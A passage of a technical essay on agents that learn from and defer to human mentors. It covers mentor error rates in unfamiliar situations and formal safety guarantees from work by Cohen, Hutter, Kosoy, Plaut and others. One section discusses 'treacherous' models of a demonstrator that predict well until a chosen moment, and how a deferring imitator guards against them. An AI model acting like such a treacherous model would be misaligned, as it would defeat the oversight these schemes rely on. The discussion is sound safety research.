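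Measuring the operators' placements instead would take more work. Single attempts by different operators have a standard deviation of about 3.2 cm, so the average of two has a typical error of 2.2 cm. Subtracting that average from the robot's aim would leave a slightly larger typical error than making no correction. Averaging three attempts would be slightly better than no correction, and matching one measurement of the robot's placement would take 40. The recordings are still essential, because the robot learned from them how to approach the slot, and they made its aim consistent enough to correct with a few measurements.

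A single correction works only if the offset is the same everywhere. If the camera is rotated, the gripper might land 1 cm to the right of nearby slots and 3 cm to the right of distant ones. A 2 cm correction, based on measurements at a middle distance, would leave errors of 1 cm in opposite directions at the two ends. The developer could instead measure the offset for a few placements at each end and fit a line to the results. Beyond the measured range, this correction is accurate only if the offset continues to follow that line.

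## Mentors who err mostly in unfamiliar or high-stakes situations

A mentor is a demonstrator who gives the agent an action, or takes over control, when the agent asks for help. Agents mostly ask when they are unsure, so a mentor's average error rate can be a poor guide to the quality of the answers. A mentor who errs on 0.2% of all steps may err on 10% of the steps the agent asks about.

### Ten thousand steps

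Suppose a task has 10,000 steps, 1% of them unfamiliar, and the mentor errs on 0.1% of familiar steps and 10% of unfamiliar ones.

| Steps | Number | Mentor's error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,900 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.2% | 19.9 |

If the errors on familiar steps are independent and there are plenty of demonstrations, perfect averaging removes about ten errors. The remaining ten all occur in unfamiliar situations. If each of those does 20 times as much harm as an error on a familiar step, averaging halves the number of errors but removes less than 5% of the harm.

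An agent that asks the mentor about every unfamiliar step, and no others, gets a wrong answer 10% of the time, about 50 times the mentor's overall error rate. Asking may still be the right choice. If the agent alone would get 40 of the 100 unfamiliar steps wrong, asking reduces the errors from 40 to 10.

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ratio between them. If the mentor erred only 17 times as often on unfamiliar steps as on familiar ones, rather than 100 times as often, the unfamiliar steps would produce 1.7 errors. Averaging on the familiar steps would then remove 85% of all errors.

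### How much unfamiliarity raises error rates

The figure of 17 comes from HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Williams developed for the nuclear industry in the 1980s. An analyst starts with a basic error probability for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. According to UKOPA (2007), a British association of pipeline operators, the largest factors are for unfamiliarity with the task (up to 17), shortage of time (up to 11), and a weak signal among noise (up to 10).

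The factor of 17 is a maximum, and analysts reduce it when a task is only partly unfamiliar. If the condition applies at half strength, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × (17 − 1) = 9. A basic error probability of 0.3% would then rise to 2.7%, or to 5.1% if the task were completely unfamiliar. Factors for different conditions multiply, so complete unfamiliarity and a severe shortage of time would together raise the probability 187-fold, to 56%. HEART can therefore produce a ratio of 100, but only when another condition compounds the effect of unfamiliarity.

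The evidence for HEART's exact figure of 17 for unfamiliarity is hard to trace. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed some 25,000 papers, with Williams assessing his own method, and found 180 with suitable participants, large enough samples and usable error counts. They set each maximum by looking at how the results clustered and estimating the worst case. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, including unfamiliarity, either because new evidence supported them or because nothing new contradicted them, but they do not specify which reason applies to unfamiliarity. The figure of 17 is therefore an expert's upper estimate.

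Records of real work give similar ratios. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), include error counts from maintenance at German nuclear plants:

| Work | Frequently performed | Rarely performed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a sequence of tasks | 3 of 3,067 | 1 of 48 | 21 |
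| Identifying or defining the task | 1 of 888 | 4 of 172 | 21 |
| Following a procedure from professional knowledge | 2 of 2,088 | 6 of 423 | 15 |

The agreement with HEART is partly luck, because the counts are very small. The last row is based on eight errors, and the 95% interval for its ratio runs from about 3 to 150. Workers made one recorded error in three attempts at sequences they performed extremely rarely, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The analysis also started from reported events, so it probably left out tasks that nobody got wrong. That would inflate the error rates most for tasks that workers had attempted only a few times.

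In simulator training, however, novelty alone made almost no difference to how often licensed nuclear operators misdiagnosed the situation, perhaps because a new scenario can consist of parts that operators have practised. They misdiagnosed 13 of 1,718 cases in standard scenarios (0.8%) and 7 of 800 in scenarios labelled novel (0.9%). In scenarios labelled anomalies, they misdiagnosed 8 of 69 cases (12%), 15 times the standard rate, though other problems, such as missing information, may have contributed. A developer should not assume that a mentor is unreliable just because a situation is new, or reliable because the mentor has coped with other new situations.

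### Difficulty, skill and time in chess

Chess allows a much larger test of which decisions people get wrong. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. A move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Most of the data came from amateurs playing online with three minutes each for the whole game.

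The researchers built a set of 600,000 moves, half of them blunders, and trained programs to identify the blunders. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Programs using measures of the position's difficulty were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures did not improve accuracy.

Most of that accuracy came from one number, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple model roughly fits the data. Amateurs choose as if each sound move were 15 times as likely as each blunder, and top tournament players as if it were 100 times as likely. The model gives these blunder rates:

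| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

A top player in a dangerous position blunders more often than an amateur in a fairly safe one. A developer who hires a better mentor will get fewer errors in both kinds of position, but the errors will still be concentrated in the dangerous ones. In a few common positions, though, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

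Skill matters more when the situation is held constant. Among moves from the same position, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, while the time available to both players predicted them with 54% accuracy. The blunder rate was nearly flat until about the last ten seconds, when it rose sharply.

These positions were difficult, but not necessarily unfamiliar. The main prediction test used the most common positions, so it shows that errors concentrate in certain situations, but not that novelty causes them. Measuring difficulty also requires knowing which moves are blunders, and developers rarely have the equivalent information for other tasks. People can partly make up for this by judging danger themselves. Anderson and colleagues showed chess players two positions and asked in which one the player had blundered. The participants were right 69% of the time, compared with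 79% for the program.

### What high stakes change

High stakes could make a mentor more careful or more flustered. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, using six reasoning tasks that people often get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings, and others could earn 13,000, more than their typical monthly income.

Students took more care with the larger bonus, spending about 40% longer on their answers, but they did significantly better on only one of the six tasks, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Error rates with the larger bonus still ranged from 40% to 90%. The samples were large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task.

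A question about breast cancer screening shows why effort helped so little. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Many people share that error, so neither averaging more answers nor thinking longer in the same way removes it. Extra care should help more with slips and hasty answers, which is consistent with the improvement on only one task.

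Other research has found that higher stakes can either hurt or help performance. Enke and colleagues cite experiments on "choking under pressure" in tests of memory, creativity and motor skill, and others in which higher stakes brought play in strategic games closer to what theory predicts. They also cite studies in which rewards slightly improved school test results.

A bonus creates less pressure than an emergency, in which mentors usually also have to hurry. In a simulated ship-control task that Xing and colleagues include, people watched for collisions while doing a second task. Their error rate rose from 0.9% in routine responses to 6.7% in emergencies when the situation was fixed, and from 1.3% to 10.6% when they had to deal with alerting targets. Because the emergencies were also urgent, we can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of haste.

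HEART attributes much more error to haste than to emotional stress. Its maximum factor is 11 for shortage of time and 2 for stress. The stress factor was 1.3 until Bell and Williams raised it. They found few studies to base the increase on, and one of those compared more anxious people with less anxious ones rather than high stakes with low. The evidence suggests that high stakes alone will not make a mentor much worse if the mentor has enough time and knows the situation, but a mentor who must decide quickly in an unfamiliar situation may do far worse.

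### Why averaging gives little help

There are few demonstrations to average in an unfamiliar situation, and often none. If there is only one, averaging leaves its error in place. Even in popular activities, most situations are rare when described in full, like the middle-game positions in the ChessFormers' training data.

More mentors would help if they made different mistakes, but people with the same training tend to make the same ones. Xing and colleagues describe a simulated accident in which ten crews had to start emergency cooling once the water level in two steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the three level gauges had stuck, at 16% and 14%, so the displayed levels never reached the trigger. Seven of the ten crews failed to start the cooling when they should have. A majority vote among such crews would fail even more often than a single crew.

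In two other simulated accidents, a larger fault masked the signs of a smaller one. In one, 9 of 10 crews got the diagnosis wrong, and in the other, 4 of 5 did. The researchers designed these scenarios to be hard, so the rates are not typical of operators' work, but the results show how competent people can fail together when they rely on the same instruments and procedures. This also happened in a real plant in 1990, when operators at Catawba in the United States watched three pressure gauges while they pressurised a reactor's cooling system. All three gauges were still shut off after maintenance, and the pressure rose too high.

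Asking the same mentor again may not help much either, because someone who has misunderstood a situation will probably give the same wrong answer twice. In another set of simulated emergencies, five crews corrected 5 of their 18 errors in carrying out actions, but only 1 of their 17 errors in understanding the situation.

An agent that asks only when unsure raises its mentor's error rate, because it sends the mentor the hardest cases. This happens even if the agent is not very good at recognising them. If it refers 90% of the unfamiliar steps in the earlier example and 2% of the familiar ones, the mentor receives 90 unfamiliar steps and 198 familiar ones, and makes about 9.2 errors on these 288 steps. That is an error rate of 3.2%, or 16 times the mentor's overall rate.

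Similarly, Anderson and colleagues found that chess players blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on, even in the same position. This is presumably because players think longer when they don't know what to do, not because thinking longer causes blunders. The study is only indirect evidence about mentors, since the players were deciding for themselves and no agent was choosing cases for them.

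The selection effect is strong only if the same situations are hard for both the agent and the mentor. A robot that has never seen a glass jar may refer every one to an operator who has handled thousands, and the operator's error rate on those referrals could be no higher than usual. But an agent that learned from recordings of its mentor is likely to have similar gaps, because situations the mentor seldom met are also rare in its training data.

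An agent that asks only when unsure also misses errors it has learned with confidence. At the junction with the misleading sign, a clone of the ten drivers gives the wrong exit a probability of 90%. If it asks only when its most probable option is below 80%, it will never ask about that junction, even if the mentor on call is the one driver who knows the road.

### Learning from similar situations

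A learner that can combine demonstrations of similar situations does not need ten demonstrations of exactly the same one. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar steps fall into ten kinds, with ten steps of each, and one action is best throughout each kind. If the mentor's ten errors are spread evenly, each kind contains one error and nine correct actions, so a learner that takes the most common action in each kind makes no errors. If the mentor instead misunderstands one kind completely, all ten errors fall within it, and combining the demonstrations removes none of them.

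The overall error rate is 10% in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from it whether pooling will work. That depends on whether the errors are independent across the situations in a group. Slips of the hand often are, but errors from misconceptions are usually correlated, because the same false belief leads to the same wrong answer wherever it applies.

Pooling can also introduce errors if the learner groups the wrong situations together. Suppose ten road hazards look alike to the learner, but seven require braking and three require swerving. A learner that always takes the most common action will brake every time and get three wrong, even if the mentor handled all ten correctly. Grouping can also hide exceptions. When Anderson and colleagues grouped chess positions by the share of legal moves that were blunders, stronger players did better in every group. The researchers found the positions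 where stronger players did worse only by examining positions individually.

For numerical actions, pooling works better when the new situation lies between known ones than when it lies beyond them. Suppose a gripper has to reach a new slot in a row, and the best aiming point, measured from the slot's edge, shifts by 0.5 cm from each slot to the next. The camera is straight, and each of eight other slots has one demonstration, with slips of 3 cm and no habits.

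| Position of the new slot | Averaging the eight | Fitting a line to the eight |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle, with four known slots on each side | 1.1 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Just beyond the end of the row | 2.5 cm | 2.3 cm |

The numbers are typical misses. In the middle of the row, the shifts on the two sides cancel, and averaging reduces the slips. Beyond the end, all the known slots lie on one side, so their average is in the wrong place. Fitting a line corrects for the shift but helps only slightly, because the slips make its slope uncertain. The most unfamiliar situations tend to be like the slot beyond the end, with known examples on only one side.

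### Measuring a mentor

A developer should measure a mentor's error rate separately for each type of situation, because the overall rate depends mostly on the common ones. The types should reflect what could make the mentor fail, such as missing information, time pressure or a switch between sub-tasks. "Unfamiliar" may be too broad a type. If the simulator results had combined novel scenarios and anomalies, the misdiagnosis rate would have been 15 in 869, or 1.7%, far below the 12% rate for anomalies alone.

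Nuclear regulators already collect data in this way. Those results come from SACADA, a database of licensed operators' performance in simulators, part of which the NRC has released. It separates five functions (noticing alarms, reading instruments, diagnosing the situation, deciding on a response and acting) and records the conditions in which operators performed them. One set that Azarm, Kim and colleagues analysed contains 25,784 data points, but the figure for diagnosing anomalies comes from only 69 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%.

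The developer then needs to weight each error rate by how often the situation occurs and how much harm an error does there. For instance, the developer might compare the mentor from the first example with another who is less careful on familiar steps but better on unfamiliar ones, when an error does one unit of harm on a familiar step and 20 units on an unfamiliar step.

| | First mentor | Second mentor |
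|---|---|---|
| Error rate on familiar steps | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Error rate on unfamiliar steps | 10% | 2% |
| Errors in 10,000 steps | 19.9 | 31.7 |
| Harm in 10,000 steps | 209.9 | 69.7 |

The second mentor makes over 50% more errors than the first but does a third of the harm. For an agent that refers only unfamiliar steps to its mentor, the second mentor is five times as reliable. The error rate on referred steps is also the one that matters for formal guarantees about agents that defer to a mentor.

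Ordinary work supplies too few rare cases to measure these rates. A random check of 1,000 steps would include about ten unfamiliar ones, and a mentor who errs on 10% of them has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The developer therefore has to stage many rare cases in a simulator or a drill. If a mentor makes no errors in 30 rehearsals, the true rate is probably below 10%, but showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 error-free rehearsals.

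Practising a case makes a mentor better at it, but the case is then no longer unfamiliar, so the results underestimate errors on cases that nobody has rehearsed. Developers should hold some scenarios back and use each only once per mentor. Drills should have the same time limits as the real task, because haste seems to cause more errors than high stakes do. People in a drill expect something to go wrong, so developers should mix the rare cases into long stretches of routine work.

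If several mentors rehearse the same rare case, the developer gets repeated demonstrations of it, which ordinary work does not provide. The scenario's designer also knows the right answer, so the developer can detect an error even when every mentor makes it. If 6 of 20 mentors fail in different ways, the most common action is probably right, and the learner can train on it. If 14 of the 20 trust the same stuck gauge, the developer should add an independent sensor or find a mentor who doesn't rely on that gauge.

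## What guarantees based on deferring to a mentor still promise

Several theorems limit how much more dangerous an agent can be than the mentor it asks for help, but none makes the agent safe if the mentor is unsafe. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) shows that a sufficiently cautious agent will probably avoid any new event "that a mentor would never cause", but this guarantee doesn't cover events the mentor might cause. Agents tend to ask for help where mentors err unusually often, so anyone relying on such a theorem needs to know exactly what it assumes about the mentor.

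### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from rewards in a world that never resets. The agent starts with a list of possible models of the world, which must include the true one, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose a plan, it first selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches β. It scores each plan by the lowest future reward that any of these models predicts in expectation, then follows the plan with the highest score.

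Suppose a familiar route earns 0.7 in every model, while a shortcut earns 0.9 in most models and 0 in one. Scored by its worst result, the familiar route gets 0.7 and the shortcut gets 0, so the agent never tries the shortcut on its own.

An agent like this would learn very little alone, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. At each step it picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if the mentor would earn more than the agent's own best score plus a random margin. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2 and the mentor would earn 0.8, an agent whose best score is 0.7 defers 5% of the time. It also defers whenever its best score is zero, meaning that each plan earns nothing in at least one of the models it takes seriously.

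Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

the agent never takes the action that makes a given event happen for the first time. Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gave to the true model. The number *c* is the relative probability of a doomed copy of that model, in which rewards drop to zero for good once the event happens.

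Until the event happens, the true model and the doomed copy predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can distinguish them. Recordings alone cannot reveal a shared error for the same reason, but here the lack of distinguishing evidence makes the agent safer. The doomed copy keeps its share of the agent's belief, and a high enough β keeps it among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then scores zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. Nobody has to define the event in advance, although it must be simple enough for the agent's models to compute.

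The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 10% and *c* is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.999999. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020) under the same title, doubts that the agent would be very useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work there, took this to mean that the agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorem rules that out in the long run but doesn't specify how long that would take.

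The performance result requires the mentor's policy to be one the agent considers possible. The safety result assumes nothing about the mentor's competence, because it doesn't cover the mentor's actions. The mentor can cause the event at any time, and the guarantee for that event then ends. If the mentor takes the shortcut once and the rewards continue, the agent can rule out the doomed copy and may start using the shortcut every day. That is an improvement if the shortcut is harmless, but if it slowly damages the robot in a way the rewards don't reflect, the agent has lost its only reason to avoid it.

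The agent doesn't necessarily take each action as often as the mentor does, either. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time. By the same logic, an action that the mentor takes by mistake once in a million steps could become routine for the agent if its reward is high.

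### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) avoids this by having the agent imitate the demonstrator instead of seeking reward. The imitator considers only the most probable models of the demonstrator, with a threshold α setting how many. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

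Suppose one model predicts that a driver will take exit A 70% of the time and exit B 30%, and another predicts 50% for each. The imitator takes exit A 50% of the time, takes exit B 30%, and asks the driver the remaining 20%. As the models come to agree, it asks less often.

The demonstrator can act at random, make mistakes and change behaviour over time. But the demonstrator's true policy must be on the list, and neither the demonstrator nor the environment may respond differently depending on who took the earlier actions. Under these conditions, the true model stays among those the imitator considers for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is now the true model's initial probability.

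While it stays there, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any action in the same situation. The imitator's own probability of choosing the action cannot exceed the demonstrator's, and asking the demonstrator can add at most the same amount. So if the demonstrator has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of entering a trap at each step, whatever has happened before, the imitator has at most a two-in-a-million chance of entering one over 1,000 steps.

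This condition is demanding because it must hold "whatever has happened before". A mentor who errs mostly in unfamiliar situations could be very safe over an ordinary run but dangerous in the situations an imitator gets into. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a result that needs only the mentor's chance of causing the event over a whole run. As that chance approaches zero, so does their upper limit on the imitator's chance of causing the event on runs where the true model stays in consideration.

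The limit falls very slowly, though. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, *w* = 50% and α = 0.5%, the true model stays in consideration with a probability of at least 99%. For an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs, the formula then gives an upper limit of about 12 billion, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The limit drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's chance is less than about one in 10⁴²⁸⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues suspect that better bounds may exist.

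Their simulation went much better than the bounds suggest. An imitator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in roughly 4% of those steps. The starting models included the true one by design, which developers can't arrange for a human demonstrator.

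### Kosoy and Cohen on a one-in-a-billion trap

Cohen announced the imitation result in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Vanessa Kosoy, who had already proved results about agents that delegate to an adviser, replied that the method was the same as hers. Cohen asked whether anything in Kosoy's algorithm limited the agent's chance of falling into a trap that the demonstrator falls into with a probability of one in a billion.

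Kosoy agreed that nothing did, because the proof assumed an adviser who never takes an unsafe action. Kosoy added that the proof extends easily to an adviser who sometimes takes unsafe actions, as long as they are much rarer than the best action. An earlier essay by Kosoy used a softer assumption that did not require any probability to be exactly zero.

Cohen wanted to limit the ratio of the agent's chance of entering the trap to the adviser's, without the programmers having to know the adviser's chance. Kosoy replied that the best bounds do require the programmers to know such numbers, and that Cohen's algorithm also has a parameter to set, α. Cohen answered that setting α requires only a guess about the prior probability of the true demonstrator model, not a separate guess for each of possibly infinitely many traps.

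Kosoy attributed the difference to their goals. Cohen's agent only has to imitate the adviser, whereas Kosoy's has to achieve nearly optimal results that the adviser does not, and so needs stronger assumptions. This seems right. An agent that looks for the best of the adviser's actions may repeat a rare one far more often than the adviser did, so its developer has to know that the rare actions are safe. The developer of an imitator needs to know less about the adviser, but the agent performs only as well as the adviser does.

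Cohen and colleagues explain that the ratio matters because a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% is much less worrying than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. People may have had a very good reason to keep the event that rare. Their theorem for whole runs does not yet give a useful ratio for such a trap, but the step-by-step limit does if the mentor is reliable in every situation the imitator could reach.

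#### How many questions the imitator needs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised another problem in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable models of the demonstrator, only one of them right, and 1,000 decisions to make. At one unknown decision, all 999 wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model predicts something other than the right action. The decisions look alike in advance, so the agent can't tell when the majority is wrong and has to ask every time. So in the worst case, the number of questions is proportional to one over the true model's initial probability. Cohen accepted this but thought such cases unrealistic, since most wrong models would soon make a wrong prediction and drop out.

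Kosoy sketched a scheme for two actions and models that make definite predictions. It assumes that treacherous models, which predict well until a chosen moment, have a total initial probability of at most ε, and that the true model has an initial probability of at least δ. The agent acts without asking the mentor only if the total probability of the models predicting one action exceeds that of the models predicting the other by more than ε, or if no model predicts the other action. Treacherous models can't change the outcome in either case. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is about 15 questions, but with the same ε and δ at one in a million, it is about 10,000.

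### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreversible mistakes. Most learning theory requires only that an agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero, which permits any number of crashes as long as they become rarer. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps gives a 37% chance of surviving them all, and 99.99% gives 90%. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the agent's, and they aim for it to approach zero as runs get longer.

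The agent chooses among a known set of candidate policies, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor's answers. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If it finds none within a certain distance, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to keep checking the candidates.

#### The similarity assumption

The agent can rely on the mentor's earlier answers because of an assumption called local generalization. If the agent is in situation *x* but copies what the mentor did in situation *x*′, its chance of survival differs from what the mentor's own action in *x* would give by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which usually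 carry a similar risk of cancer. If *L* is one percentage point per millimetre, treating one spot as the mentor treated the other changes the chance of survival by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure of distance has to reflect more than size.

This also restricts the kinds of mistakes the mentor can make. The mentor in this model always takes the same action in the same situation, so it never slips at random. The mentor also can't make an isolated serious mistake. Suppose the mentor treats the 3.1 mm spot correctly but mistreats the 3 mm spot, lowering the chance of survival by 20 points. Copying the treatment of the larger spot would then be 20 points better than the mentor's own choice, but the assumption allows a difference of only 0.1.

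Serious errors must therefore cover whole regions of similar situations and worsen gradually from the edges inward, which makes them systematic. The theorem doesn't protect against them. If the mentor answers wrongly in an unfamiliar situation, the agent can reuse that answer in similar situations without incurring regret, because the mentor would have made the same mistake in those situations.

#### What few questions means

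Even with a perfect mentor and the similarity assumption, an agent that asks only rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps, and *L* equal to 1 across the full range of situations, no single wrong action adds more than a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe. The mentor always avoids catastrophe, but an agent that asks in 1,000 sections and guesses in the other 9,000 avoids it in only about one run in 77,000.

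The positive result requires a set of candidate policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. With such a set, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both fall toward zero as the run gets longer. The rate depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2025 paper, the number of questions grows with the number of steps *T* as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when *n* is 1, and about 530,000 when *n* is 10. With ten dimensions, halving the limit on regret requires a run about four million times as long.

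That paper also extends the result to agents that pursue reward in worlds with irreversible changes. It compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an irreversible mistake at the first step still counts against the agent even if it acts as well as it can afterwards. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs to measure the similarity of situations perfectly.

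#### The same regret with two mentors

An agent that matches either of the two mentors compared in the previous section has zero regret, but its risk of an irreparable error depends on which mentor it matches. On 100 unfamiliar steps, the first mentor errs 10% of the time and the second 2%. If a tenth of those errors are irreparable, the first mentor has a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps without an irreparable error, and the second has an 82% chance.

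If the mentor is almost sure to fail, even a much worse agent has little regret. For example, if the mentor survives 0.9% of the time and the agent 0.45%, the difference is less than half a percentage point. The 2025 paper compares the logarithms of the two chances instead, so halving the chance of survival counts as equally bad at any level. Under either measure, an agent with little regret can still be dangerous if its mentor is. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent.

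### Golden handcuffs

An agent that expects high rewards has a lot to lose from trying something new. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use this to decide when an agent should hand over control. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −*L*. The policy with the highest expected future reward usually chooses the actions, but a mentor takes over whenever that expected reward falls to −1 or below.

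If an agent has probability *q* of getting a reward of −*L* at every step from now on, and otherwise gets rewards close to 1, its expected reward is about 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. This falls to −1 when *q* is 2/(*L* + 1). When *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. With enough time, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The share of actions chosen by mentors falls towards zero, though it can fall slowly. At step *t*, the chance of starting a random turn is *t* to the power −1/3, and the turn lasts ln(*t*)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. If γ is 0.99, then by the millionth step turns last about 230 steps and start after about 100 steps of the optimising policy, so mentors still choose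 about 70% of the actions. Their share is about 26% at a billion steps and 4% at a trillion.

These turns matter for safety because the mentors can make mistakes during them. If each mentor action has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing the event, 700,000 actions bring the total chance to about 7%.

#### Why the optimising policy is never first

The agent considers every computable model of the world and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program of *K*(*E*) bits can recognise an event *E*, then one of the agent's models predicts that everything goes on as usual until *E* first happens, and that every reward after that is −*L*. This model's relative weight is roughly 2 to the power −*K*(*E*), and no observation can refute it before *E* happens. So if *L* is large enough, the prospect of causing *E* always lowers the expected reward below −1, and the optimising policy either avoids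 *E* or defers to a mentor.

The agent is also wary of later occurrences, because there is a model in which disaster follows the second time, another in which it follows the third, and so on. These models need extra bits to specify the number, so they have less weight. Ebtekar and Cohen's Corollary 6 combines these effects. The optimising policy can cause the *n*th occurrence of *E* only if

*n* × (log₂(*n* + 1))² > *L* × 2^(−*K*(*E*) − *C*)

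where *C* is a fixed constant. Suppose the right-hand side is 100. For *n* = 9 the left-hand side is 9 × 3.32² = 99.3, which is too small, and for *n* = 10 it is 10 × 3.46² = 119.7. The optimising policy therefore cannot cause any of the first nine occurrences. Mentors must have caused all nine before it could cause a tenth.

| Right-hand side | Occurrences that only a mentor can cause |
|---|---|
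| 1 | the first |
| 10 | the first 2 |
| 100 | the first 9 |
| 1,000 | the first 36 |

A larger *L* therefore lets the guarantee survive more mentor errors, but the limit on how often the agent defers out of caution grows in proportion to *L*, and parts of the limit on lost performance grow with its square. The agent also can't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it may avoid an achievement because no mentor has managed it. Every extra bit needed to describe *E* doubles the *L* required, so an event that takes 20 more bits needs an *L* about a million times larger.

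Nobody can calculate the right *L* for a real task, because the agent Ebtekar and Cohen describe is not computable and *C* is unknown. The example shows how the guarantee behaves, but an engineer couldn't use it to choose *L*. The tolerance for repeated errors also helps only with events that people can survive, such as near misses, because if the first occurrence is fatal, it doesn't matter who would have caused the second.

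The result makes no assumption about how good the mentors are. It establishes that a mentor must cause the event first, so it rules out the event only if no mentor ever causes it. A mentor who is safe when working alone may not be safe here, because mentors take over in situations that other policies have created. For example, a mentor who would never have driven onto an icy mountain road may have to take the wheel halfway down it.

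### Why adding mentors can make an agent less safe

Averaging works better with more demonstrators if their errors are independent, but a guarantee about who acts first can get worse. One mentor's mistake is enough to set the precedent, even if the other mentors act correctly. If ten mentors each have an independent 1% chance of causing an event during their turns, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

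| How the agent uses ten mentors | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone in turn | 9.6% | 1% |
| They act only on a majority vote | about 0.00000002% | 1% |

Shared errors make a vote unreliable, but they lower the risk in the first row, because ten mentors who always make the same mistake are no riskier than one. The table assumes that each mentor does as much work as a single mentor would. If the ten instead divide that work equally and are equally careful, each carries about a 0.1% risk and the total stays near 1%.

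Adding a mentor can weaken the safety guarantee, even if that mentor rarely acts. Ebtekar and Cohen also apply their result to actions that all the mentors avoid, provided short programs can describe the mentors. The result no longer covers an action if any mentor has some chance of taking it. But adding a mentor can strengthen the performance guarantee, because the agent learns to match the best mentor. Adding a bold expert to a cautious team may therefore improve the agent's results while reducing the number of actions it will never be the first to take.

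A developer can treat a committee as a single mentor. Its members vote before anyone acts, so a slip by one of them sets no precedent. Voting takes longer, and it doesn't correct a misconception that most members share. For actions that can't be undone, the developer could require a unanimous vote.

### Choosing mentors and preparing for their mistakes

#### One safe action and a safe way to stop

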